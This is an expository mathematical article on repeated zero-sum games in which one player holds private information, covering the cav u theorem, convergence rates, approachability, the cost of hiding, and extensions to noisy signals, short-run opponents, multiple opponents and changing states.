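A hint that moves the uninformed player's belief one tenth as far reveals only about one hundredth as much information. From an even prior, playing Top with probability 0.6 in state a and 0.4 in state b moves the belief by 0.2 on average, summed over the two states, and reveals 0.02 nats. Playing it with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 moves the belief by 0.02 and reveals 0.0002 nats. This is why, in a game of known length, revealing information slowly can give the informed player a total gain that grows with the length of the game, even though it adds nothing to the long-run average.

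Neyman's bound is slightly weaker than the first when there are two states, but stronger when there are many. The table gives the number that multiplies M/√n in each bound when all states are equally likely.

| Number of states | From squared movements | From entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.26 |

With a million states and 10,000 rounds, the first bound on the gain is 10M per round, which is useless because no two payoffs differ by more than 2M. The entropy bound is 0.053M per round. It holds even for infinitely many states if the prior has finite entropy.

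Could a better proof show that the gain disappears faster than 1/√n? Neyman reproduces a game by Shmuel Zamir which rules this out. The two states are again equally likely:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The Bottom row is the Top row with its signs reversed, so player 1 can guarantee 0 without using its knowledge by choosing between them with a fair coin. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 at every belief by balancing Left against Right. So u and cav u are both 0 everywhere, and in the long run the knowledge adds nothing to player 1's average payoff per round. But to hold player 1 to 0, player 2 must play Left with probability 1/4 in state a and 1/2 in state b. At any probability between these, Top has a positive expected payoff in state a and Bottom has one in state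 b. Zamir proved that the per-round value of the n-round game is at least some positive constant divided by √n, so player 1's total gain grows without limit as n increases.

Neyman extends this to many states by combining several copies of the game, each with its own secret. In every round player 1 chooses which copy counts, so it can exploit one secret for a while and then move on to the next. The gain in the combined game again matches his upper bound up to a constant factor.

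### A strategy for player 2 that is safe from bluffing

So far player 2 has known player 1's strategy, which it needs to calculate its beliefs. If it guesses the strategy wrongly, it can lose badly. Suppose that in the hiding game player 2 expects player 1 to open with Top in state a and Bottom in state b, but player 1 does the reverse. In state a, player 2 sees Bottom, becomes certain that the state is b and plays Left from then on. Player 1 then switches to Top and earns 1 in every later round, four times the value of the game. The same happens in state b. Player 2 never corrects its mistake, because Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 0 or 1.

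The last step of the proof is to find a single strategy for player 2 that works against everything player 1 might do. By the minmax theorem, player 2 has a strategy for the n-round game that holds player 1's average payoff to at most v_n(p). Player 2 can play it for n rounds, then start again, ignoring everything that happened before. Player 1 may use its memory of earlier blocks to choose how to play the next one, but it is still choosing a strategy for an n-round game, so it averages at most v_n(p) in every block. In the hiding game, blocks of 10,000 rounds hold player 1's average to 0.26.

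The drawback is that player 2 must first work out its best strategy for a game of 10,000 rounds. Aumann and Maschler had a more direct method, which Sorin describes as making player 2 "immune against any bluffing strategy". It comes from Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Blackwell studied games in which each round produces a list of payoffs instead of one number, and asked which region a player can force the average list to approach. The method is therefore called approachability.

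Player 2 doesn't know its actual losses, but it sees both players' actions and knows the tables. It can therefore calculate what its average loss so far would be if the state were a, and if it were b. It chooses its actions to bring each average below a fixed target.

The targets come from a straight line that touches the graph of cav u at the prior p and never goes below the graph. The target for state a, l_a, is the line's height at belief 1, and the target for state b, l_b, is its height at belief 0. If player 2 meets both targets, its expected loss is at most p × l_a + (1 − p) × l_b, which is the line's height at p and therefore equals cav u(p).

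When the two states are equally likely, the line is flat in both of our main examples, so both targets are 1/4 in the hiding game and 1 in the hinting game. At p = 0.9 in the hiding game, the targets are 0.01 for state a and 0.81 for state b. Player 2 protects itself almost completely in the likely state and accepts a large loss in the unlikely one. Weighted by the states' probabilities, the targets average 0.09.

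In each round player 2 then does the following.

1. It works out by how much each running average exceeds its target, counting 0 if it does not.
2. If neither exceeds its target, it plays any column.
3. Otherwise it divides the two excesses by their sum, which gives weights q for state a and 1 − q for state b. It plays its best mixed strategy in the average game at q.

Suppose that in the hiding game the average for state a is 0.03 too high and the average for state b is 0.01 too high. Then q is 3/4, and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4 and Right with probability 3/4. Whatever row player 1 chooses, the expected weighted average of the next payoffs is 3/16, which is below the target of 1/4.

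The same argument works in general. At weights q, player 2 can hold the weighted payoff to u(q), which is at most cav u(q). This in turn is at most the height of the line at q, which is the weighted average of the two targets. So the next payoff tends to pull the running averages back towards their targets, whatever player 1 does. The number q only measures which of the two averages is further off target, although it enters the calculation like a belief. Player 1 can't mislead player 2, because player 2 draws no conclusion about the state from the rows it sees.

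The speed of convergence follows from a bound on d_t, the distance after t rounds between the pair of running averages and the region where both targets are met. On average, t² × d_t² grows by at most 4M² per round, where M is now the length of the longest payoff list, treated as a vector. The expected distance after n rounds is therefore at most 2M/√n. In the hiding game, this bound is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

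If player 1 plays Top in every round of the hiding game, and player 2 plays Left whenever the averages are on target, the first Left brings the average for state a to 1. Player 2 then plays Right for three rounds, until the average is back at 1/4, and starts again with Left. In state a, player 1 therefore earns an average of exactly 1/4 per round over each group of four rounds. If player 2 had known that Top meant state a, it could have held player 1 to 0. By protecting itself this way, player 2 may therefore miss a chance to exploit a careless opponent.

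According to Renault, it was Elon Kohlberg who showed that the approachability strategy is optimal for player 2 in the repeated game.

### The theorem in full

With finitely many states and actions, perfect monitoring and one informed player, the zero-sum repeated game has value cav u(p) at every prior p. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees cav u(p) per round in a game of any length. Player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most cav u(p) + 2M/√n per round in a game of n rounds, for every n, where M is again the length of the longest payoff list. Neither player needs to know when the game will end.

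In a game of known length, v_n(p) is at least cav u(p) and exceeds it by at most the bound from squared movements. If the players instead discount later rounds, the value tends to cav u(p) as the weight λ on the first round tends to 0.

### Long-run goals other than the average payoff

Both of Player 2's safe strategies depend on adding up payoffs round by round. Castellon Koltun and colleagues study payoffs that no finite number of rounds can affect, which they call tail measurable. These payoffs cannot always be broken down into payoffs for each round. For example, a payoff may depend on whether a player takes some action infinitely often.

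Player 1 still cannot guarantee more than cav u(p). The proof uses a reply for player 2 that tracks the information instead of the payoffs. Player 2 chooses a plan that does well given its current belief and changes it only when the belief has moved noticeably. Because the belief is a martingale between 0 and 1, it eventually settles down, so player 2 needs only finitely many new plans, and play before the last one has no effect on the long-run payoff. To use this reply, player 2 must again know player 1's strategy.

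Their game without a value has two equally likely states, a and b, and the players take turns to choose L or R. The payoff to player 1 depends on who chooses L infinitely often:

| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 does | −1 | 2 |
| Only player 1 does | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1/4 here. In state a it always plays R. In state b it tosses a fair coin once and, depending on the result, plays L for ever or R for ever. With probability 1/4 the state is b and player 1 plays L, which earns at least 1. In the remaining cases player 2 sees only R, and the state is a with probability 2/3. Player 2's average loss is then 0 whether it chooses L infinitely often or stops choosing it.

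But player 2 cannot hold player 1 to 1/4 with any single strategy. If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, it can play R for long enough to predict, with as little error as it likes, whether player 2 will keep choosing L forever. If so, player 1 keeps playing R and earns −1 or 2, an average of 1/2. If not, it keeps playing R in state a and earns 0, but switches to L in state b and earns at least 1, which again averages at least 1/2. So no number is both an amount player 1 can guarantee and an amount player 2 can hold it to.

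In this game, L matters even if a player chooses it ever more rarely, although such rare choices could not affect an average. Castellon Koltun and colleagues therefore construct a second version, in which L counts only if a player chooses it in more than a tenth of its turns in the long run. The gap between 1/4 and 1/2 remains. It is still an open problem which properties of a long-run payoff are enough to give the game a value.

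## What does hiding cost, and how does the cost change with the length of the game?

In a very long game, player 1 earns cav u(p) per round. In a single round it can earn more, because it has no reason to hide anything. The value per round of an n-round game lies in between. We can work it out exactly for short games, and general results describe how fast it approaches cav u(p) as the game gets longer.

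### Four benchmarks

Four amounts per round matter here:

- v_1(p), the one-shot value, is what player 1 can guarantee if there is only one round.
- v_n(p) is what it can guarantee in a game of n rounds.
- cav u(p) is what it can guarantee in the long run.
- u(p) is what it could guarantee if it did not know the state.

These values always satisfy u ≤ cav u ≤ v_n ≤ v_1. We call v_1 − v_n the cost of hiding, the amount per round that player 1 loses because player 2 can learn from its actions. The difference v_n − u is the value of information. Their sum, v_1 − u, is what the knowledge is worth in a single round.

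In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) work out these amounts for three games. Two are the hiding game and the hinting game with rescaled payoffs. In the third, player 1 gets 6 or 4, depending on player 2's column, if its row fits the state, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 can reliably choose the column that gives 4 only if it knows the state. Player 1 should use its knowledge in every round. It then gets an average of 5 in the first round and 4 in each later one, so v_n is 4 + 1/n.

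With equally likely states and five rounds, the games compare as follows.

| Game | u | cav u | v_5 | v_1 | Cost of hiding | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hiding game | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.057 |
| Hinting game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jacquemet and Koessler's third game | 2.5 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

In the last game the cost of hiding is 0.8 even though player 1 hides nothing, because the term covers both what player 1 loses by keeping quiet and what it loses when player 2 finds out. In the hinting game, v_n is 2 for n = 1 and exactly 1 for every larger n, so the whole cost of hiding appears when the game goes from one round to two.

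The value of information is never negative in a zero-sum game, because player 1 can always play as if it did not know the state, even if player 2 is aware that it does. But player 1 can still do worse than an uninformed player if it uses the information badly. This happens in a hiding game of three or more rounds if player 1 follows the state from the start.

### Working backwards from the last round

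After the first round of a game with n + 1 rounds, the players face a game of n rounds in which player 2's belief has replaced the prior. This gives the recursive formula

(n + 1) × v_{n+1}(p) = max min [payoff in this round + n × average of v_n at the new belief].

Player 1 chooses the probabilities of the rows in each state to maximize the bracket, and player 2 chooses the probabilities of the columns to minimize it. The average is over the rows that player 1 might play, and each row gives a posterior by Bayes' rule. Player 2's column affects only the payoff in this round, because player 2 learns nothing from its own choice.

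The formula also shows why v_n never rises with n. Like cav u, v_n is concave in the belief, because player 1 can always begin with a private draw that splits the prior. Its average over the new beliefs is therefore at most v_n(p). Suppose that v_n is at most v_{n−1} at every belief. Then we can replace n − 1 of the n copies of v_n in the bracket with v_{n−1}, and the remaining copy with v_n(p), without lowering the total. The result is the formula for n × v_n(p) with an extra v_n(p) added, so (n + 1) × v_{n+1}(p) ≤ n × v_n(p) + v_n(p). Dividing by n + 1 gives v_{n+1}(p) ≤ v_n(p). When n = 1, the only copy is replaced with v_1(p), so the argument doesn't need an earlier case.

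### The hiding game, round by round

In the hiding game, Top fits state a and Bottom fits state b. The two states are symmetric, so with an even prior we need only consider strategies that play the fitting row with the same probability x in both states. Such a strategy guarantees x/2 in the first round. After seeing the row, Player 2 assigns probability x to the state that row fits.

In a two-round game, the second round is worth 1 − x, because the one-shot value at belief q is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The total is x/2 + 1 − x = 1 − x/2, which is largest when x is 1/2. Player 1 should therefore hide in the first round and use its knowledge in the second, for a total of 3/4.

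Applying the formula at other beliefs gives a two-round total of 1 − q/2 when q is between 1/2 and 2/3. The three-round total is then x/2 + (1 − x/2) = 1 for any x in that range, so a small hint in the first round neither helps nor hurts Player 1.

In the four-round game, the last three rounds are worth 1 at every belief between 3/7 and 4/7, so player 1 can move player 2's belief to 3/7 or 4/7 in the first round without lowering its later payoff. It does this by playing the fitting row with probability 4/7, which earns 2/7 in the first round instead of 1/4. The total over four rounds is 9/7.

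In the five-round game, player 1 hides in the first round. A hint would gain only 1/2 for each unit it moves the belief, while the four-round total, which is highest at a belief of 1/2, falls by 4/7 per unit near that point. The five-round total is therefore 1/4 + 9/7 = 43/28.

Dividing by the number of rounds gives the values that Jacquemet and Koessler report, apart from a factor of ten in their payoffs.

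| Rounds | v_n | Hide until the last round | Cost of hiding | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.3125 | 0.179 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

### The burst at the end

Hiding until the last round earns 1/4 in each of the first n − 1 rounds and 1/2 in the last, an average of (n + 1)/(4n). Jacquemet and Koessler point out that this is optimal for up to three rounds and very slightly below the optimum after that. Player 2 can predict that the informed player will use its information in the last round, but can't prevent the gain because it still assigns probability 1/2 to each state.

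To see why player 1 should leak a little before the end of a longer game, suppose k rounds remain after the current one and player 1 plays the fitting row with probability 1/2 + δ. Player 1 gains δ/2 now, but hiding is worth δ² less in each later round, because u(p) = p(1 − p) falls by δ² when the belief moves by δ from 1/2. The net gain δ/2 − kδ² is largest at δ = 1/(4k), where it equals 1/(16k). For k = 3, this suggests δ = 1/12, close to the exact answer of 1/14.

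Over the whole game these small gains add up. If player 2 plays its best mixed strategy at its current belief, as in the proof that player 1 cannot beat cav u, the total worth of the knowledge is at most

1/4 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))/16.

The 1/4 comes from the final round, and the rest comes from the leaks in earlier rounds. The sum grows like the logarithm of n, as does the amount player 1 can secure. Even over a million rounds, knowing the state is worth at most 1.15 in total, whereas the general upper bound of M/√n per round would allow a total of 1,000.

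### Impatience and an uncertain end

An impatient player 1 uses more of its knowledge early. *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria* (2018) considers a first round with a third of the total weight, followed by an endless game with the other two thirds. With these weights, it seems foolish for player 1 to use its information too much or not to use it at all.

The hiding game confirms this. Let λ be the weight on the first round. Playing the fitting row with probability 1/2 + δ in that round and hiding afterwards earns

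λ(1/4 + δ/2) + (1 − λ)(1/4 − δ²),

which is largest at δ = λ/(4(1 − λ)), or at 1/2 if that number is larger. With λ = 1/3, player 1 should play the fitting row with probability 5/8. It then earns 0.260, compared with 0.25 for hiding and 0.167 for full use. With λ = 1/2, hiding and full use both earn 0.25, but a probability of 3/4 earns 0.281. Full use is best only if the first round carries at least two thirds of the weight.

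An uncertain end has a similar effect. Suppose the game stops with probability λ after every round, so that it lasts 1/λ rounds on average. The game reaches round t with probability (1 − λ)^(t−1), so expected payoffs are weighted as in a discounted game, up to a constant factor. No round is known to be the last, so there is never a safe time for player 1 to use his private knowledge in a burst. The players face the same situation in every round, except that player 2's belief may have changed.

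In the hiding game, this removes most of the knowledge's value. Balancing gains against later losses in every round, as before, shows that player 1 can average at most 1/4 + λ/(16(1 − λ)). This bound is 0.257 if the game has a one in ten chance of stopping after each round. If the game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know it, player 1 can average at least 0.275. In total, the knowledge is worth at most 0.07 when the end is uncertain, compared with at least 0.25 when it is known.

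*Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* covers games of uncertain length in which both players have the same information about when play will stop. As the expected number of rounds grows, the total payoff divided by that number tends to the same limit as v_n. If only one player has private information about the game, knowing more about when play will stop makes little difference in a long game, because each player has a strategy that is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long game. *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with incomplete information* (2012) proves that when both players have private information about the game, unequal knowledge of its length can produce any value between the amounts that the two players can secure in the infinite game.

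### Games in which hiding earns nothing

Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, calls a game almost-fair if u is 0 at every belief. Player 1's only advantage is then its knowledge, so its total payoff, n × v_n, is what that knowledge is worth over the whole game. This total grows at most like √n.

Zamir's game reaches that rate because player 1 gains from small hints. Suppose a hint raises or lowers player 2's belief in state a by δ, with equal probability. Player 2's best reply at the old belief is slightly wrong for both new beliefs, and player 1 gains exactly δ in that round. Player 1 loses nothing later, since hiding is worth 0 at every belief. It should therefore maximize the total movement in player 2's belief, which takes many small hints. If it uses its knowledge fully in the first round, it gains 1/2 in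 that round and nothing afterwards.

From an even prior, the limit on squared movements allows a total movement of at most √n/2. As Sandomirskiy (2012) recounts in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States*, Mertens and Zamir found that the greatest possible total movement, divided by √n, tends to the height of the standard normal curve at its p-quantile, the point with a share p of the area to its left. In Zamir's game, √n × v_n(p) tends to the same number. This limit is 0.399 for p = 1/2, 0.175 for p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.027 for p = 0.01. With equally likely states, player 1 therefore earns about 0.4/√n per round, which over 100 rounds is 0.04 per round and 4 in total.

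Other almost-fair games have a total that stays bounded however long they last. Here is one of the simplest:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the two states are equally likely, player 1 can play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. It earns 1/2 on average in the first round and nothing afterwards, because player 2 then knows which column to play to avoid a loss. No strategy earns a larger total, even over a million rounds.

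The difference comes from how player 2's best reply depends on its belief. In this game, Right is a best reply whenever state a is at least as likely as state b, and Left is a best reply otherwise. If player 2 thinks state a is 70 percent likely, a hint that moves this to 65 or 75 percent gains player 1 nothing, because Right is still the best reply. Player 1 can gain only by moving the belief across 50 percent. In Zamir's game, player 2's best reply is to play Left with probability (2 − p)/4, which changes continuously with the belief p, so every hint makes the reply to the earlier belief slightly wrong.

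Sandomirskiy turns this into a general test. If a list of Q mixed strategies contains a best reply for player 2 at every belief in the average game, then player 1's total gain is at most Q times the most that a change of state can alter the payoff in a single cell. For the game above, this bound is 2 × 2 = 4, which is well above the true 1/2 but does not depend on n. Models of insider trading pass the test if prices move in whole units of currency, because the insider then has to reveal a good deal with each price change.

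In the other direction, Sandomirskiy proves that the total grows like √n if player 2's best reply is unique along some range of beliefs and takes infinitely many values there. He expects the test to separate the two kinds of game completely, but it is not known whether the uniqueness condition is necessary.

The total worth of the knowledge, n × (v_n − u), therefore depends heavily on the game. The table again assumes equally likely states.

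| Rounds | Bounded game | Hiding game | Zamir's game | Hinting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | at most 0.57 | about 4 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | at most 0.86 | about 40 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | at most 1.15 | about 400 | 1,000,000 |

### Very large sets of states

With infinitely many states, player 1's gain above cav u can shrink more slowly than 1/√n per round if too much of the prior probability lies on very unlikely states. Neyman's bound rules this out only for priors with finite entropy. Sandomirskiy found the exact condition under which beliefs cannot move by more than a multiple of √n in total. It is that the sum of

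p_k × √(ln(1/p_k))

over all states k must be finite, which is a weaker requirement than finite entropy.

For example, number the states 2, 3, 4 and so on, and let the probability of state k be proportional to 1/(k × (ln k)^r). The entropy is finite only if r exceeds 2, but Sandomirskiy's sum is finite whenever r exceeds 1.5. When r is between 1 and 1.5, the gain in some games shrinks only about as fast as 1/n^(r−1). With r = 1.25, the gain in such a game falls by a factor of about 3 between 100 rounds and 10,000, compared with a factor of 10 at the usual rate.

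If the state can be any number in a continuous range, the gain need not shrink as the game gets longer. Sandomirskiy constructs a game in which player 1 keeps an advantage over cav u of at least 1/2 per round, however long the game lasts. He calls the game pathological because its payoffs jump at every point as the state varies.

These slow rates also require both players to have infinitely many actions. Neyman announced that if player 1 has I rows and player 2 has J columns, the gain per round is at most 4M × √(2IJ ln 2)/√n, however many states there are. For a two-by-two table, this bound is about 9.4M/√n.

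## What changes when observation is noisy, the secret changes or both sides hold secrets?

So far we have assumed that player 2 sees every action, stays for the whole game and has no secret of its own, and that the state never changes. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows which parts of the theory depend on them.

### Signals instead of actions

Suppose player 2 sees only a signal after each round, and the signal's probabilities may depend on both players' actions and on the state. Player 1's play is now non-revealing if, whichever column player 2 chooses, each signal has the same probability in every state that player 2 considers possible. So player 1 may play differently in different states, as long as the signals give player 2 no information about the state. Renault reports that the theorem still holds, with long-run value cav u(p), if u(p) is redefined as the value of the stage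 game under this weaker restriction.

This can matter a lot, as in a variant of the hiding game where Middle is the right row in state a and either Top or Bottom is right in state b.

| | a: Left | a: Right | b: Left | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 sees the rows, u(p) is p(1 − p), as in the hiding game, and the long-run value at an even prior is 1/4. Now suppose player 2 sees only a lamp, which turns green after Top, red after Bottom, and either colour with equal probability after Middle. Player 1 can play Middle in state a and choose Top or Bottom with equal probability in state b. The lamp is then green half the time in both states, so player 2 learns nothing about the state, and player 1 can use its knowledge fully in every round and earn 1/2 per round forever.

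This depends on the two ways of playing being exactly indistinguishable. Suppose the lamp fails to light one time in ten after Middle but always lights after Top and Bottom. To reveal nothing, player 1 must now play Middle equally often in both states. That brings u(p) back to p(1 − p) and the long-run value back to 1/4, the same as when player 2 sees every row. In a short game the faulty lamp still helps player 1, because a player who always chooses Middle in state a waits ten rounds on average for the first failure.

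Noise alone therefore does not protect the secret in a long game. Suppose that in the original hiding game player 2 sees the correct row 60 percent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Each signal is then equally likely in both states only if player 1 plays the same way in both, so the long-run value is still 1/4.

Noise does slow the approach to that value. With observed actions, player 1's gain above cav u shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T in a game of T rounds. With signals that don't depend on the state, the general bound is of order 1/T^(1/3), and Renault reports that neither order can be improved. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a game 1,000 times as long with these signals, compared with 100 times as long with observed actions. For signals that depend on the state, Mertens found a worst case of order (ln T/T)^(1/3).

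Player 2's safe strategy also has to change, because player 2 can no longer calculate what it would have lost in each state. In Perchet's (2018) *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, the player instead estimates the probabilities of the signals and considers every way the opponent could be playing that would produce them. It then looks for a mixed action that keeps its payoffs in the target region against all of these. Perchet proves that a player can steer its average payoffs into a convex region exactly when such an action exists for every possible set of signal probabilities.

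### Opponents who stay for only one round

Sometimes player 2 must accept a lower payoff in a round to observe player 1's move. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) adds a third column to the hiding game, which we can call Look. It gives player 1 a payoff of 2 whatever the row and the state, so in any single round it is player 2's worst choice. But player 2 sees player 1's row only in rounds when player 2 plays Look.

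A patient player 2 can play Look in one round out of a hundred, chosen at random. It loses at most 0.02 per round on average by doing this, and over a long game it sees as many rows as it needs. Player 1 therefore cannot use its knowledge for long, and the value at an even prior is still 1/4.

The example also suggests where the cube root comes from. If player 2 looks in a share ε of the T rounds, looking lowers its average payoff by an amount proportional to ε. It sees only about εT rows, so player 1 can still gain something like 1/√(εT) per round from its knowledge. The sum of these two amounts is smallest when ε is about 1/T^(1/3), and both are then about that size.

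If player 2 is replaced by a sequence of opponents who each play one round, none of them will ever play Look. Each knows what earlier opponents did and saw, and would benefit if one of those opponents had played Look, but cares only about its own payoff. Player 1 can therefore follow the state in every round and earn 1/2, twice what it gets against a patient opponent.

When the opponents see every action, Waizmann shows that player 1 gets cav u(p), just as it does against a single patient player. The proof that player 1 can't do better only requires player 2 to reply well to its current belief, without looking ahead. The same is true with noisy signals if player 2's choice of column doesn't affect which rows it can tell apart. Waizmann credits Beaud and Sorin, who studied the same question in 2000.

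The opponents' expectations of player 1 can also matter. In another of Waizmann's games, player 1 has an additional row that yields 1/3 against Left or Right but −2 against Look. With an even prior, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody looks and player 1 earns 1/2. In another equilibrium, player 1 plays the additional row often enough to make looking worthwhile for each opponent in its own round, and earns 2/7, the same as against a patient opponent.

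The opponents also need to know which columns were played earlier. Suppose that in the hiding game the public signal shows only whether the last round ended on the main diagonal, meaning Top with Left or Bottom with Right. An opponent who knows the last column can work out the row from the signal, and player 1 is held to 1/4. If opponents don't know the earlier columns, there is an equilibrium in which each opponent chooses a column by tossing a fair coin and player 1 earns 1/2. Both signals are then equally likely whatever player 1 does, so later opponents learn nothing from them.

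If instead the informed player is replaced every round, the advantage moves to the uninformed player. An informed player who stays for one round has no reason to protect the secret for its successors. In the hiding game, the first would earn 1/2 by following the state, which would reveal it, and its successors would earn nothing. Waizmann proves that when actions are observed, a patient uninformed player can do as well in equilibrium as if it had known the state, provided that the informed players have no action that is strictly best in two different states.

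### Two opponents who watch the same player

An informed player may also face several opponents at once. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, gives the example of the United States negotiating with Russia and Iran. The United States may want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. It can't do both if Russia and Iran watch each other's negotiations.

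Pahl's model has one informed player and two uninformed opponents, and everyone sees all the actions. In his main example, player 1 plays the hiding game against player 2 and the hinting game against player 3. Both games have the same state, which is a or b with equal probability. Played separately, the games would be worth 1/4 and 1, for a total of 1.25.

Player 1's usual strategy in the hinting game earns 1 by moving player 3's belief to 1/4 or 3/4. Player 2 sees the same hint and updates in the same way. The hiding game is worth only 3/16 at either belief, so the total falls to 1.1875. This is also the most that player 1 can guarantee, since it is the concavification of the sum of the two u functions.

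Player 1 may still get the full 1.25 in equilibrium, because it can earn 1 in the hinting game without giving a hint. Suppose that it and player 3 repeat this cycle of four rounds, whatever the state:

| Round | Row | Column | Payoff in state a | Payoff in state b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Top | Middle | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Top | Right | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | Bottom | Right | −2 | 2 |

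The average is 1 in either state, and the rows contain no information. Player 3 could save an average of 2 by playing Right instead in round 1 or round 2, but player 1 can respond by giving the hint, after which player 3 again loses at least 1 per round. A similar cycle gives player 1 an average of 1/4 in the hiding game. If player 1 deviates, the other two players can hold it to 1.25 in either state.

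Pahl proves that whenever both games have equilibria of this non-revealing kind, player 1's equilibrium payoff can be any number from the amount it can guarantee to the sum of the separate values, here from 1.1875 to 1.25. The upper end depends on a threat that player 1 might not want to carry out, since giving the hint would lower its payoff in the hiding game by 1/16 per round. The equilibrium concept doesn't require player 1 to be willing to carry out its threats. Pahl also finds that in some other games, player 1 cannot reach the sum of the separate values in any equilibrium. If the secrets in the two games are independent, what player 1 reveals in one game gives away nothing about the other, and player 1 always gets the sum.

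### A secret that changes

In the standard model the secret never changes, so revealing it is permanent. But a firm's costs change, and a country's arsenal may too. In 2006 Renault extended the model to a state that follows a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Only player 1 sees each change. Renault proved that these games still have a long-run value, and Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille took the analysis further in 2010.

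The main difference is that player 2's information becomes outdated. Suppose that there are two states and the current one continues with probability 0.9 each round. If player 2 learns the state for certain, they will give it a probability of 0.9 after one round, 0.82 after two and only 0.55 after ten. Player 1 therefore regains private information, and usually does better by revealing information repeatedly instead of once.

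We can solve the hiding game by hand if the state continues with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. Player 1 proceeds as follows:

- When player 2 thinks the states equally likely, player 1 plays the row that fits the state. It earns 1/2 on average, and player 2 learns the state. In the next round, player 2 gives that state a probability of 2/3.
- When player 2 thinks one state has probability 2/3, player 1 plays the fitting row if the other state is true. If the likely state is true, it tosses a fair coin between the rows. Suppose that a is the likely state. Against Left, player 1 earns 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and against Right it also earns 1/3.

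In the second case, Top reveals that the state is a, so player 2 again assigns probability 2/3 to a in the next round. Player 1 plays Bottom with probability 2/3, which leaves player 2 thinking that the two states are equally likely. Over a long game, player 2 therefore considers the states equally likely in 2/5 of the rounds and assigns probability 2/3 to one of them in the other 3/5. Player 1 averages 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.4 per round.

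Player 2 can hold player 1 to this payoff by remembering only the last row player 1 chose. Player 2 plays Right with probability 0.8 after Top and Left with probability 0.8 after Bottom. One can check this by giving player 1 a credit of 0.6 whenever its last row does not fit the current state, and 0 otherwise.

| Last row fits current state? | Player 1 now plays | Expected payoff | Expected change in credit | Sum |
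|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The fitting row | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Yes | The other row | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| No | The fitting row | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| No | The other row | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The sum is never above 0.4 and the credit is never above 0.6, so Player 1's total over n rounds is at most 0.4n + 0.6, and the long-run value is exactly 0.4.

If the state stays the same from one round to the next with some other probability r between 1/2 and 2/3, the same reasoning gives a value of r/(4r − 1). At r = 1/2, each round's state is independent of the last, so player 1 can use its knowledge without revealing anything about later states, and it earns 1/2. If the state never changes, player 1 earns 1/4.

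*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds the value and player 1's best strategy when there are two states, rounds are very short and players discount the future. When player 1 reveals nothing, player 2's belief drifts towards the long-run frequencies of the two states. The algorithm divides the possible beliefs into ranges where player 1 should reveal nothing and ranges that player 1 should keep the belief out of.

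If the belief starts inside a range that player 1 should avoid, player 1 immediately splits it between the two ends. If the belief is drifting down towards such a range, player 1 starts revealing information gradually once the belief reaches the upper end. This keeps the belief there until, at a random moment, it jumps to the lower end. In the standard model, by contrast, player 1 never needs to reveal information gradually.

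Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also solve versions of the hiding game and the open game in which state a can turn into b but b never changes. In the hiding game, player 1 should never reveal anything. Player 1's payoff is then the discounted average of u(p) as the belief in a falls towards 0. For example, if the discount rate equals the rate of switching, an even prior gives a payoff of 1/6. In the open game, player 1 should always reveal the state, and the value is 0.

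A changing state also alters the effect of patience. In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, Shaiderman (2025) shows that if player 2's prior equals the chain's long-run frequencies, the discounted value never rises as the players become more patient. If both players instead learn the first state, drawn with those frequencies, the expected value never falls. In the solved hiding game, the value for very impatient players would be 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Both values approach 0.4 as the players become more patient.

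Shaiderman uses these two results to bound the gap between the value and its long-run level. If the chain can reach every state from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle, the gap is at most of order λ log(1/λ), where λ is the weight on the first round. The known bound for a fixed state is of order √λ. For λ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 0.001 and 0.01. Nobody knows whether the new bound is the best possible.

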